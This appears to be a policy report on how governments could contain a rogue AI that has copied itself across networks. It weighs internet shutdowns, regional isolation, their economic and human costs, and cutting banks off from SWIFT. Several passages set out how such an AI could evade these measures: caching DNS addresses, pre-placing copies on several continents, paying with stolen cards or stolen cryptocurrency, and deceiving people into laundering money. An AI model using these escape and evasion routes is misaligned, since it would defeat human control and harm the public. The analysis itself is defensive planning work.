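None of the three methods would remove copies that are already running, and a shutdown would make them harder to remove. Owners normally find infected machines with tools that download the latest threat information, and they fix weaknesses with patches from the manufacturer. Without the internet, someone would have to deliver the threat information and patches on disks or over private connections. The shutdown would stop the AI from spreading between sites, but a copy inside a company or university might still spread over the local network, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

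Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary. Gruetzemacher, who like Vermeer argues for separating containment from removal, was one of its two peer reviewers, so their agreement on this is not fully independent.

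In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (Keating, 2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more skeptical about using one AI to control another. He was glad that people in national security had begun to study the problem. Vermeer told Keating that he considers an extinction-level AI catastrophe unlikely but thinks losing control of an AI is likely enough to prepare for.

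Keating adds that Vermeer's options assume people still control their governments and military command systems, and that an AI may know about the options as well as its opponents do. Such knowledge would be especially useful against a DNS shutdown, because an AI could prepare by saving some addresses, which is easy to do and hard to notice. Preparing for the loss of the backbone or the cables would take more effort, because the AI would need copies of itself in many networks and on several continents beforehand.

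### Separating one region from the rest

If a worldwide shutdown isn't feasible, governments could try to divide the internet into regions. Vermeer favors local, regional and national responses that partners have planned together, rather than a single American action. Rothenberger and colleagues compare this kind of problem to finding a minimum cut, or "min-cut", which is the smallest set of links whose removal separates two parts of a network. For a government that must act quickly, the number of organizations that own those links, which was two in Iran, matters more than the number of links.

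The operator at either end of a link can disconnect it. A government that controls its own end of every link can therefore isolate its territory without anyone else's consent. Isolating another country from outside requires every foreign network connected to it to take part. This helps explain why the internet shutdowns that Rothenberger and colleagues knew of in 2017 were all local and self-inflicted.

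It is hard to cut a country off from the internet from outside. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, two American Tier 1 networks, Cogent and Lumen (formerly CenturyLink), said they would stop serving customers in Russia. Russia stayed online because its operators also had connections through other companies. Other countries would face the same problem if a rogue AI were running in a country whose government refused to act. A few large carriers could reduce that country's capacity, but isolating it completely would require every carrier that connects it to the rest of the world to take part, including those in countries friendly to its government.

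DNS is no better for isolating one country. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, to revoke Russia's top-level domains, and ICANN refused. Bortzmeyer, writing for RIPE's technical blog, judged that removing ".ru" from the root would be technically easy but would not cut Russia off cleanly. Many Russian resolvers probably already query the ".ru" servers directly, and others could do the same, so the names would work in some places but not others. Removing ".ru" would also not affect a server in Moscow that uses a ".com" name or no name at all.

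The United States could more easily isolate itself. Vermeer thinks this might be possible if the government made all American Tier 1 networks withdraw their routes. The government would also need compliance from cloud and content companies with private cables, foreign carriers with equipment in the country, and satellite operators. All of them have property or customers in the United States, so the government would at least know whom to order. Many of their international connections meet in a few cities. According to Stronge, Miami, New York and Los Angeles each have more international circuits than Washington.

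If the United States cut only its sea cables, its traffic could still reach other continents through Canada or Mexico. To prevent this, it could also cut its land connections, which would do more damage to trade, or persuade both countries to cut their own overseas links at the same time. Land networks continue south through Central America, so the second option would also require those governments to join or Mexico to cut the connections across its southern border. An island country such as Japan or New Zealand has no land connections to other countries, so it could isolate itself by disabling its sea cables and satellite links, though it would need the cooperation of any foreign company that controls them.

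A separated region also has to keep its own internet working. According to Bhatia, if India lost all contact with the outside, the root servers there would keep answering for about seven days and could then stop, because they would no longer be receiving updates. The operator of one of the 13 root servers explained on the NANOG list that a script automatically withdraws a site's routes once its copy of the root zone has expired and the server starts returning errors. Providers could enter the addresses of the ".com" and ".in" servers by hand, but those servers must be reachable inside the country. A separation that might last for weeks would therefore need preparation, or domestic hospitals and shops could lose services that nobody meant to cut.

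If governments cut the links between regions, they could clean and reconnect the regions one at a time, which a worldwide shutdown would not allow if everyone restored service together. Two neighbors that had removed the AI could reopen the links between them while the others stayed cut off, but each would have to trust the other's inspection. If ten regions declared themselves clean, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that all ten were right. One missed copy could then spread through every reconnected region. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as proof that a region is clean, and on how to exchange that proof while the links between them are down.

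## What losing the internet costs

Estimates of the losses from a shutdown lasting days or weeks vary widely. For a single day in the United States, common methods give figures from $0.8 billion to about $85 billion, and none of them includes deaths.

### How the estimates work

Many published figures use a method from *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a study from the Brookings Institution. West collected 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. For a nationwide shutdown, his formula amounts to this:

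Loss = annual GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × internet share of GDP × 2.54

West gets the 2.54 by counting the direct loss as 1 and adding 1.54, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. For a regional shutdown he also multiplies by the share of the population affected, and for a mobile shutdown by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. If a government blocks only certain apps, he replaces the internet share with 0.23 percent, an estimate of what free online services add to the American economy.

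West calls his total conservative because it leaves out lost taxes and lost business confidence, among other things. But the formula also counts an order placed a day late as lost for good, and assumes that every job the internet supports stops at once.

Some of his regional figures also look far too high. West estimates that a mobile shutdown of just over a week in Rohtak, in northern India, cost $190 million. Rohtak district has about a million people, less than 0.1 percent of India's population. For the district alone, the formula gives a loss of about half a million dollars a day, so losing $190 million would have taken about a year. He may have counted the population of a much larger area. India accounts for 40 percent of his $2.4 billion total, so similar errors elsewhere in India would matter.

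CIPESA, an African internet policy group, also counts the savings businesses lose when they go back to working by hand as a cost of a shutdown, according to The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017). It argues that losses continue after service returns because supply chains take time to recover.

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) applies both methods to any country and produces what NetBlocks calls rough estimates. Its last listed update, from November 2021, added data for 2020 and began raising West's internet shares for G20 countries by 10 percent a year from the date of publication. If the tool still does this, it uses an American share of about 14 percent in 2026, up from the 5.4 percent West quotes, whether or not the internet economy has grown that much.

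Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, estimates that a day offline costs $23.6 million per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. The estimates are based on studies of economic growth, one of which found that doubling mobile data use adds an average of 0.5 percentage points to growth in GDP per person. Deloitte assumes that losing all mobile data for a year would cost as much as doubling it gains, then divides the result by 365 and scales it up to include fixed lines.

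The assumption about doubling probably makes the method understate the cost of a complete shutdown. People who lose all their data can't reach their bank, whereas people who get twice as much may just watch more video. Deloitte worries instead that the method overstates the cost, because the growth studies cover years rather than days. Two other methods it tried gave $45 million and $75.2 million for highly connected countries.

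Deloitte also estimates that halving connection speeds would cost only 0.15 percent of daily GDP, compared with about 2 percent for a full shutdown in a highly connected country. But halving speeds would only double the time an AI needs to copy its weights. Deeper cuts would cost more, approaching the cost of a shutdown at very low speeds, where services start to fail.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, has tried to estimate the cost from past shutdowns. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) uses data on 92 countries. Governments often cut the internet during unrest, and unrest also harms the economy. To separate the two effects, the model first predicts shutdowns from factors such as elections, past shutdowns and the government's technical ability to impose one, then compares the predicted shutdowns with GDP. This isolates the effect of shutdowns only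 if elections and technical ability don't affect GDP in other ways. Tagat and colleagues describe their results as correlations, and the link with GDP was no longer statistically significant once they included data on Covid-19.

Tagat and colleagues also seem to misread their main result. They report that a one-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of a shutdown goes with a 15.6-point fall in GDP per person, but their model's estimate is for the change from no shutdown to a certain one. A one-point rise would go with a fall of about 0.16 percent.

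The formula that the Internet Society (2025) publishes for its online NetLoss calculator is simpler:

Loss = estimated effect of one day × 100 × daily GDP × days offline × share of that year's shutdowns of the same type

In its worked example, ten days without internet cost India $83 million. The last factor is odd because it lowers the calculated cost of a total blackout if the government also blocked many apps that year, even though the blackout itself is no different.

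The methods disagree by a factor of about a thousand for one day without internet in India:

| Source of the estimate | Loss per day |
|---|---|
| Internet Society's worked example | $8 million |
| Tagat and colleagues, in their text | $68 million |
| Deloitte's rate for poorly connected countries | $84 million |
| COST, as quoted by Tagat and colleagues | $1.4 billion |
| Tagat and colleagues, in their table of countries | $8.0 billion |

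The lowest and highest figures are both in dollars adjusted for India's lower prices, so currency does not explain the gap. Tagat and colleagues cite the difference between $68 million and $1.4 billion as a sign that other methods may overstate losses, but their own table includes a figure more than five times higher than COST's.

Top10VPN, a site that reviews VPNs and campaigns against shutdowns, uses COST to produce the best-known annual totals. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts 212 shutdowns in 28 countries and puts their cost at $19.7 billion. The total was $7.69 billion in 2024 and $24.61 billion in 2022, the highest since the series began in 2019. These totals include social media blocks and severe throttling as well as blackouts.

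Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the 2025 total. Roughly $3.73 billion of that comes from a single practice, which let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western web pages load. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after a year because it assumes that users have moved to other services by then. They probably start moving much earlier, so a constant daily cost overstates the harm from blocking an app. This reason for overstatement doesn't apply to a total blackout, because users have no other service to move to.

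### What past shutdowns cost

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost $90 million, or $18 million a day. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the blocked services made up 3 to 4 percent of Egypt's output. The estimate covers only lost telecom and internet revenue. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) notes that it leaves out losses in other businesses that needed a connection, such as tourism and call centers.

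In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined the ousted president, Hosni Mubarak, and two of his officials about $91 million for damaging the economy (Los Angeles Times, *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet*, 2011). The fine is almost the same as the OECD's estimate, but the court may have relied on that estimate, so the match doesn't confirm it. Another court scrapped the ruling in 2018 (Arab News, *Egypt scraps Mubarak ruling over telecoms shutdown*, 2018).

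Filterwatch cites an estimate that Iran's January 2026 shutdown cost 5 trillion tomans a day, about $35 million at the market exchange rate at the time, but the basis of the estimate is unclear. Deloitte's rate for moderately connected countries would give about $60 million a day for Iran's 90 million people, and the table in *Net Loss* gives $2.4 billion in price-adjusted dollars. At $35 million a day, the 88-day shutdown that followed would have cost about $3 billion. The true figure could be lower because domestic services kept running, or higher because businesses ran out of savings. Nobody can cleanly separate the shutdown's cost from the damage the airstrikes did.

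In one of the longest regional shutdowns, India cut Kashmir's phone and internet service in August 2019 and did not restore fast mobile internet until February 2021. The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that businesses lost about $2.5 billion in the first four months. That is about $21 million a day for roughly seven million people, or around 50 times Deloitte's per-person rate for poorly connected countries. But the government also imposed a curfew and told tourists to leave, so the internet shutdown caused only part of the loss.

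Myanmar's military cut internet access after its coup in February 2021. The World Bank put the cost at nearly $2.8 billion by December, according to Tagat and colleagues, and more than a third of the companies it surveyed said limited access severely constrained their business. Top10VPN also gives $2.8 billion, so the two figures may share a source.

These totals mostly come from formulas or surveys applied to countries during a revolution, war or crackdown. None of the losses was measured directly, for example by comparing businesses that kept their connection with similar ones that lost it.

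### One day without internet in the United States

The United States has about 340 million people and produces about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, put the digital economy at 10 percent of GDP in 2022. Those figures give the following estimates:

| Method | Calculation | Loss in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's 2016 rate | 34 × $23.6 million | $0.8 billion |
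| Deloitte's rate at current incomes | 2 percent of $85 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Output of the digital economy | 10 percent of $85 billion | $8.5 billion |
| The same with West's multiplier | $8.5 billion × 2.54 | $22 billion |
| All output | $85 billion | $85 billion |

Higher incomes account for about a factor of two in this hundredfold spread. Deloitte's rate assumes a GDP of $43,500 per person, while US GDP per person is now about $91,000. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much work stops. Deloitte's method counts only a small loss of productivity. The digital economy figure assumes that the sector loses all its output and the rest of the economy loses none. The highest figure assumes that the whole country stops working.

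The last assumption is clearly wrong for a single day, because farmers can still harvest and builders can still build. But the digital economy figure also leaves out many businesses, such as warehouses and airlines, that may stop when their software loses its connection. People would make up some of the lost work later. A lasting loss of $5 billion to $25 billion therefore seems plausible for the first day, although no study has tested this. West estimated in 2016 that a week offline would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion, or $7.7 billion a day.

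The $85 billion is an upper limit only on the output lost that day. It doesn't include spoiled food, damaged machines, the cost of restarting or the deaths of people who cannot get help.

### Emergency calls, hospitals and supplies

NENA, an association for emergency-call professionals, estimates that Americans make about 240 million emergency calls a year, or around 650,000 a day. Many phone calls travel over the same equipment as internet data, so a crude shutdown could stop most emergency calls, as the Rogers and Optus outages did on a smaller scale.

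The Optus failure of September 2025 affected 605 emergency callers and was linked to two deaths, or about one death per 300 callers. At that rate, a day without emergency calls in the United States would lead to very roughly 2,000 deaths. An estimate based on two deaths could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It might be too high because many American emergency calls are accidental or not urgent, or too low because Australians could still borrow a phone on another network.

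US regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so 2,000 deaths would be valued at $26 billion, more than all but the highest estimate of the day's economic losses. Keeping voice calls running could therefore reduce the harm more than sparing any single industry would. But an AI could use a voice network to send data slowly, so officials might have to restrict calls to emergency numbers.

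Hospitals can treat patients without the internet, but they lose remote records, outside laboratory results and the ability to consult specialists elsewhere. According to West, a mobile shutdown around a parade near Islamabad in March 2015 affected a major hospital. The New York Times, citing local doctors, reported in October 2019 that at least a dozen patients in Kashmir had died because they could not call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. Indian officials denied that the restrictions had caused any deaths. Deaths from a shutdown are hard to count, partly because the shutdown also stops families and doctors from reporting them.

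Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment, provide better data on hospitals. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients insured by Medicare, the public program mainly for older people. But a study of the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals for about a week in 2017, found no increase in deaths, although hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. An internet shutdown might disrupt each hospital less than ransomware does, because it may leave internal systems running that ransomware can disable. However, ambulances can take patients to another hospital after a ransomware attack, which would help much less if every hospital were offline.

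Without the internet, pharmacies might be unable to check prescriptions or bill insurers, even with medicine in stock. In February 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims. In an American Hospital Association survey the next month, 74 percent of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorizing treatment, even though their own internet connections still worked.

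Food distribution could run into the same problem. United Natural Foods, a large American grocery distributor, took its systems offline after a cyberattack in June 2025. Shelves in some supermarkets emptied within days because the company had trouble processing orders, though it still had food. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops in July 2021 when an attack on a software supplier disabled its checkouts. Some shops can accept cards offline and collect the money later, but they bear the risk that the customer cannot pay.

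The power grid would probably hold up better at first. Grid operators often have private communication lines, and much of the equipment runs automatically. When a cyberattack on the satellite operator Viasat cut remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines in February 2022, the turbines kept producing electricity. The danger is that something else breaks while engineers cannot see it or call each other. Phone masts and network equipment need power, so a blackout during a shutdown would make both the grid and the communication networks harder to repair.

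### How harm grows with duration

The first hours of an internet shutdown can be deadly even if the economic loss is small, because emergency callers may need help within minutes. Most businesses can absorb some disruption at that stage because they have goods in stock, their customers can wait and their staff can write receipts by hand.

This slack disappears over the following days. Deloitte cites a study of a ten-day internet outage in the American Midwest that put the total cost at more than $65 million for makers of car parts and more than $20 million for makers of electrical parts, with greater losses toward the end. Deloitte also describes how the closure of two General Motors parts plants led more than 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down. A factory with a week's supply of a component may lose nothing for six days and then stop completely, so multiplying one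 day's cost by the number of days can give a badly wrong estimate.

Hospitals show the limits of working on paper. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advises them to prepare for at least four weeks without critical technology. The University of Vermont Medical Center took about that long to restore its electronic records after a cyberattack in October 2020, which cost it more than $50 million. During the outage, the hospital could still phone other hospitals and order supplies. A national shutdown would cut off much of that outside help while tired staff were doing more work by hand.

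After several weeks, even organizations that have kept working can run short of money. Change Healthcare's owner had to advance billions of dollars to doctors and hospitals that could not bill insurers. In a wider shutdown, lenders would find it harder to decide who needed help and to send the money. Some businesses would close for good, and others might move abroad. The OECD warned in 2011 that Egypt would find it "much more difficult" to attract foreign companies after its shutdown, according to the Associated Press.

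Longer shutdowns also give people time to adapt. Shops can switch to cash, doctors can agree on a place to meet, and couriers can carry disks between offices. These workarounds would reduce some losses, but they are unlikely to replace systems that handle millions of transactions a day. How quickly harm grows therefore depends heavily on which services the shutdown leaves running.

### With and without a domestic network

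Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 offer a rough comparison. In January, the authorities cut off the domestic network too, but they began to restore domestic services after about a week. Filterwatch attributes this reversal partly to the economic damage. In the second shutdown, which began in February, the authorities left domestic services running and kept the shutdown going for 88 days.

The comparison is imperfect because the government faced protests in January and a war from February, and may have been willing to accept more damage in wartime. Still, a domestic network lets people pay for food and order medicine without a connection abroad, though it doesn't help exporters or anyone whose work depends on a foreign service.

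The United States has no separate national network, but many of the services Americans use run on servers inside the country. If officials cut only the international links, much of daily life might continue, as long as those services had no unnoticed dependencies abroad. The same measure would do much more harm to a smaller country that keeps its hospital records or payroll software in foreign data centers. That country could reduce the harm by keeping working copies at home and running drills with its international links cut.

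If officials also cut the domestic internet, the United States would have less to fall back on than Iran had during its second shutdown. Some hospitals, utilities and government agencies have private networks, but many of these run over lines leased from the phone companies that would have to carry out the order. A fallback network reserved for essential services would need its own equipment, and its users would have to keep it separate from machines the AI might already control. Connecting more hospitals, pharmacies and shops could save more lives, but it would also make it harder to keep the AI out.

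## Cutting banks off from SWIFT

Financial measures can leave hospitals and emergency lines connected. Removing banks from SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network, is one that governments have already used across borders. The EU has done this to about 30 Iranian banks and more than 100 Russian ones, so there is a fair record of how long it takes and what workarounds exist.

### How a disconnection works

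SWIFT connects more than 11,000 banks, other financial institutions and companies in more than 200 countries. It does not monitor or control the messages they send, and leaves the banks to judge whether a payment is lawful. It is therefore not set up to stop all payments for, say, rented servers, but it can stop serving a particular institution. SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and follows EU rules because it is a Belgian company.

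The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), which cut off the first Russian banks, shows that such a rule needs few provisions. It prohibits providing "specialised financial messaging services" to seven banks listed in an annex, and to any entity established in Russia that one of them owns by more than 50 percent. The Council adopted it on 1 March 2022 and published it the next day, but the ban applied only from 12 March, which gave other banks ten days to finish payments and make new arrangements. SWIFT then disconnected the seven banks. Only a separate asset freeze could lock the money they held at other banks.

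### Iran in 2012 and 2018

The EU first used this measure against Iran's nuclear program. On 15 March 2012, after weeks of public discussion, the Council adopted a decision that was the legal basis for the disconnection, according to Mondaq's *EU decision leads to SWIFT disconnect of Iranian financial institutions*. SWIFT (2012) announced the same day that it would disconnect the Iranian banks at 16:00 GMT on 17 March, and its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30. The EU removed many of them from its sanctions list in January 2016, after the nuclear deal, and SWIFT reconnected them.

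In 2018 the United States pressed SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and the EU opposed it. The United States had left the nuclear deal in May and reimposed its sanctions on 5 November. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that American officials had told SWIFT it could face sanctions itself if it kept serving the banks, while the EU tried to forbid it to comply. SWIFT announced the suspension of some Iranian banks the same day the sanctions returned, citing only the stability of the financial system and no EU regulation. Gulf News' *Iran cut off from SWIFT banking system* reports that the disconnection was due the following weekend, and JNS's *SWIFT to disconnect from Central Bank of Iran* includes the central bank among those affected. An American government could probably get banks disconnected without European consent, but only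 by threatening a company outside its jurisdiction.

### Russia since 2022

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the European Commission, the United States, Britain, Canada and several EU countries announced that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. The seven banks that lost access on 12 March included VTB, the country's second-largest lender. Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, the third-largest, kept their access (Cryptonewz, 2022). EU officials said they had spared these two because they handled most payments for Russian oil and gas, which Europe was still buying. The EU cut off Sberbank in June.

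The list has grown ever since. In February 2025 the EU added 13 banks, according to Meduza's *E.U. adopts 16th sanctions package against Russia* (2025). That summer the Commission proposed adding another 22 and introducing a stronger measure, according to European Interest's *EU sanctions Russia’s energy sector and banks*. The EU now bans its companies from almost any transaction with the listed banks, including messaging, which suggests that officials found removal from SWIFT too weak by itself. By 23 July 2026, more than 100 Russian banks were under such bans, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). NV's *EU blocks 33 Russian banks from SWIFT* estimates that EU restrictions then covered roughly half of Russia's banking sector. On 23 November the Commission proposed removing about 60 more banks from SWIFT, according to Xinhua's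 *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

The delay depends on what counts as the decision:

| Case | Starting point | Next step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 | Council decision, 15 March | Cutoff, 17 March | 2 days |
| Iran, 2018 | SWIFT's announcement, 5 November | Cutoff, 10 or 11 November | 5 to 6 days |
| Russia, first seven banks | Joint announcement, 26 February 2022 | Cutoff, 12 March | 14 days |
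| Russia, July 2026 package | Commission proposal, 9 June | Adoption, 23 July | 44 days |

SWIFT's own work took little of this time, since in 2012 it gave the hour of the cutoff two days ahead. Most of the delay came from negotiation and the wind-down period. Negotiation can still weaken sanctions in the fifth year of a war. Agence Europe's *EU adopts a 21st package of sanctions far less ambitious than expected* reports that member states dropped several measures from the July package and that Greece obtained an exemption for shipping liquefied gas. In an emergency the EU could skip the wind-down and accept the unfinished payments. But even the two days in 2012 were about 18 times as long as Palisade's model needed to copy itself from Canada to India.

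### Payments that got through

The simplest way around a disconnection is to use a bank that still has access. For more than three months after 12 March 2022, a Russian company could move its account from VTB to Sberbank. The Russian arm of Austria's Raiffeisen Bank also stayed connected and became a main channel for payments in euros. The Commission still had about 60 banks to propose in November 2026, which suggests that this route remained available throughout.

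Russian use of SWIFT has nevertheless collapsed. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025) says Russian users sent 70 million messages in 2022, 55.5 percent fewer than the year before, and 18 million in 2024. That implies about 157 million in 2021 and a fall of almost 90 percent by 2024. The agency belongs to a country at war with Russia and does not explain how it got the figures. It also says payments within Russia almost disappeared from SWIFT. They probably moved to a Russian network, so the fall in messages overstates how much Russia's foreign business shrank.

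That network is SPFS, which the Bank of Russia runs. It had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 at the end of 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The participants at the end of 2024 included 177 foreign ones from 24 countries, a Bank of Russia official said in TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*. SPFS thus works well as a domestic replacement but has stopped growing, perhaps partly because joining has become risky for foreigners. In July 2026 the EU banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank because of its link to SPFS, according to *21st package of sanctions*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

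SPFS is also limited because it carries only messages, as the Bank of Russia notes, so it is useful to banks that already hold accounts with each other. More members would not remove this limit. A Russian exporter can sell oil to an Indian refiner and receive rupees in an account in Mumbai without SWIFT. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister said that billions of rupees had piled up in Indian banks and that Russia could not use them. The payments had gone through, but Russia bought too little from India to spend the money.

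China's CIPS is larger and does more, because it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. FXC Intelligence (2026) counts 1,791 participating institutions at the end of March, 194 with direct access and the rest connecting through them. CIPS handled an average of 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) a day in May 2026 and a record 1.22 trillion yuan on one day in April. Its use surged in March after the American attacks on Iran, and reports linked the surge to oil deals and to tolls that Iran wanted in yuan for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. But the yuan still accounts for less than 3 percent of payments through SWIFT, compared with 51 percent for the dollar. CIPS also relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions, so for now it is more useful for avoiding the dollar than for avoiding SWIFT.

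Some trade avoids banks altogether. Ukraine's intelligence service mentions cash and netting, in which companies set off what they owe each other and pay only the difference. Barter also avoids banks, but it is slow. In 2021 Sri Lanka agreed to pay off a $251 million debt for Iranian oil by sending Iran $5 million worth of tea a month, which would take more than four years.

Cryptocurrency moves much faster. Blockchain analysts estimated that A7A5, a ruble-backed token linked to the Russian payment network A7, passed about $100 billion in total transfers within a year of its launch in early 2025. The same money can be transferred many times, so the underlying trade is certainly worth less. The July 2026 package extended the EU's transaction ban to 14 more crypto platforms, in Georgia, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus. Setting up a new platform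 is much easier than setting up a new bank.

### Effects on trade and output

The effect of a SWIFT cutoff on an economy is hard to measure because governments have never used one alone. *Sanction or Financial Crisis?* (2019) reports that Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.2 million barrels a day to 1 million in 2012. But the EU's embargo on Iranian oil took effect that July, and the United States was tightening sanctions on Iran's central bank. The later recovery in exports doesn't separate the causes either, because the EU lifted its embargo in the same month that SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks.

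*Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) builds an index of sanctions intensity from daily newspaper reports and relates it to Iran's exchange rate, inflation and output over three decades. It estimates that without sanctions, Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year instead of 3. The 2012 SWIFT cutoff is one of many events that raise the index, so the estimate covers the cost of all the sanctions together and doesn't isolate SWIFT's share.

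Russia's case has the same problem. All seven banks that the EU removed from SWIFT were already on Western asset-freeze lists, so most business with them was already illegal (US Trade Monitor, *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network*, 2022). The wider package also included sanctions on Russia's central bank (Stamegna and Boehm, *Russia's war on Ukraine*, 2022). Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, predicted in 2014 that losing SWIFT would shrink the economy by 5 percent. It shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022, according to revised official figures, but this is a poor test of his prediction because Russia had not lost SWIFT completely and oil prices were high.

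Economists at Germany's central bank and the Technical University of Darmstadt came closer to isolating the effect. They used records from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for settling large payments, to track individual accounts of Russian banks that came under different sanctions at different times. Exclusion from SWIFT reduced payments with these accounts more than any other measure did. This is good evidence that a cutoff hurts the listed banks, but weaker evidence that it hurts the country, because companies there can switch to other banks.

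Oil exporters under sanctions have largely been able to find other buyers. In the year after the EU embargo and the price cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports to the countries that imposed them fell by about 91 percent, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), but sales elsewhere rose enough to keep the total almost unchanged. Roughly 90 percent of Iran's crude exports reach China, after transfers between ships and relabeling as Malaysian oil. Iran has been selling this oil since its banks lost access to SWIFT for the second time, so buyers are evidently finding ways to pay. Specialized machinery and parts are harder to replace, and the paper assumes that a country never recovers 50 to 80 percent of the trade it loses in them, compared with 5 to 10 percent for crude oil.

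The Commission's statistics support a weaker claim than its statement that its sanctions have "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system". EU exports to Russia in 2025 were 66 percent below their 2021 level and imports were 83 percent below, but these falls reflect direct bans on many goods as well as trouble with payments. The same statement includes a forecast that Russia's economy will grow by 1.3 percent in 2026.

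### Harm to third countries and patients

Countries that trade with the target also lose a way to pay and be paid. The EU spared Sberbank and Gazprombank at first to protect its energy supply, but countries with less influence over the list cannot make such exemptions. Their banks may also become targets. The EU's July 2026 list includes a bank in Mongolia, a Chinese bank and the Indian subsidiaries of Sberbank and VTB.

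The SWIFT cutoffs also became part of a dispute over food exports. In June 2022 the EU disconnected the Russian Agricultural Bank, which handles payments for grain and fertilizer. Russia demanded the bank's reconnection as a condition for staying in the agreement that let Ukraine export grain across the Black Sea, and left the agreement in July 2023. Russia had other complaints, so the bank was probably not the only reason, but the dispute over its SWIFT connection hurt importers in Africa and Asia, among others.

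Governments usually allow payments for food and medicine. In 2018 the US Treasury secretary said Iran could still use SWIFT for humanitarian purposes, although bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network* (2018) reported fears for the country's medical supplies on the day of the announcement. Human Rights Watch found a year later that some Iranian patients could not get medicines because banks and suppliers feared American penalties. A bank earns little from one shipment of insulin and risks a large fine if it misreads the rules. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), which deals mainly with blocked websites, describes a general weakness of exemptions, which is that companies go further than the law requires and often keep their restrictions after a government lifts sanctions.

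### What a cutoff could do to an AI

Unlike a sanctioned bank, which cannot easily become a different bank, an AI can switch banks whenever it can get into another account. The copy of the AI in Cologne, for example, uses an ordinary German bank that is not under sanctions. If the EU disconnected that bank, the AI could pay for its server with a stolen credit card instead. Visa and Mastercard carry card payments over their own networks, which is why they had to suspend their Russian business separately in March 2022. Renting a server with two H100s costs at most about $5,800 a month, which is well within the limit of many company cards.

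Criminals have already used stolen credentials to send fraudulent orders through SWIFT. In February 2016 hackers who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT access to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to transfer nearly $1 billion of Bangladesh's money. People and software at banks along the way checked individual payments and stopped most of the orders, one of them because of a spelling mistake, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. US prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea. A list of sanctioned banks would not have stopped the orders, because they came from a legitimate central bank.

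North Korea is also the best example of an adversary that raises money by hacking after losing SWIFT. SWIFT disconnected the last North Korean banks in 2017. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. At $8 an hour per server, that would rent more than 20,000 servers with two H100s each for a year, if the thief could launder all of it and find that many servers for rent. North Korea has people abroad to help launder the money, and an AI might have to hire or deceive people to do this. But an AI would need far less money to keep a few hundred copies running.

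An AI's payments may also become harder to spot by their pattern. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore set out how it will supervise AI agents that can start payments without a person checking each one. As companies start using such agents, a series of small transfers at three in the morning will look less suspicious. Payment records would be among the better clues to where an AI was renting computers, and a broad SWIFT cutoff would mean fewer new records. The US Treasury has used SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds since 2001, but its agreement with the EU covers only terrorism, so using the data to look for an AI would need a new legal basis.

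A cutoff might help if the AI's computers were in a country whose government refused to switch them off. The target would then be that government, which cannot change banks as easily as an AI can. Disconnecting the country's banks would make it harder for the data center's operator to buy replacement chips and other equipment abroad, and sanctioned countries struggle to find substitutes for such specialized goods. But it would not stop the data center directly, because the operator pays for electricity and staff in local currency and the chips already installed could keep running for years.

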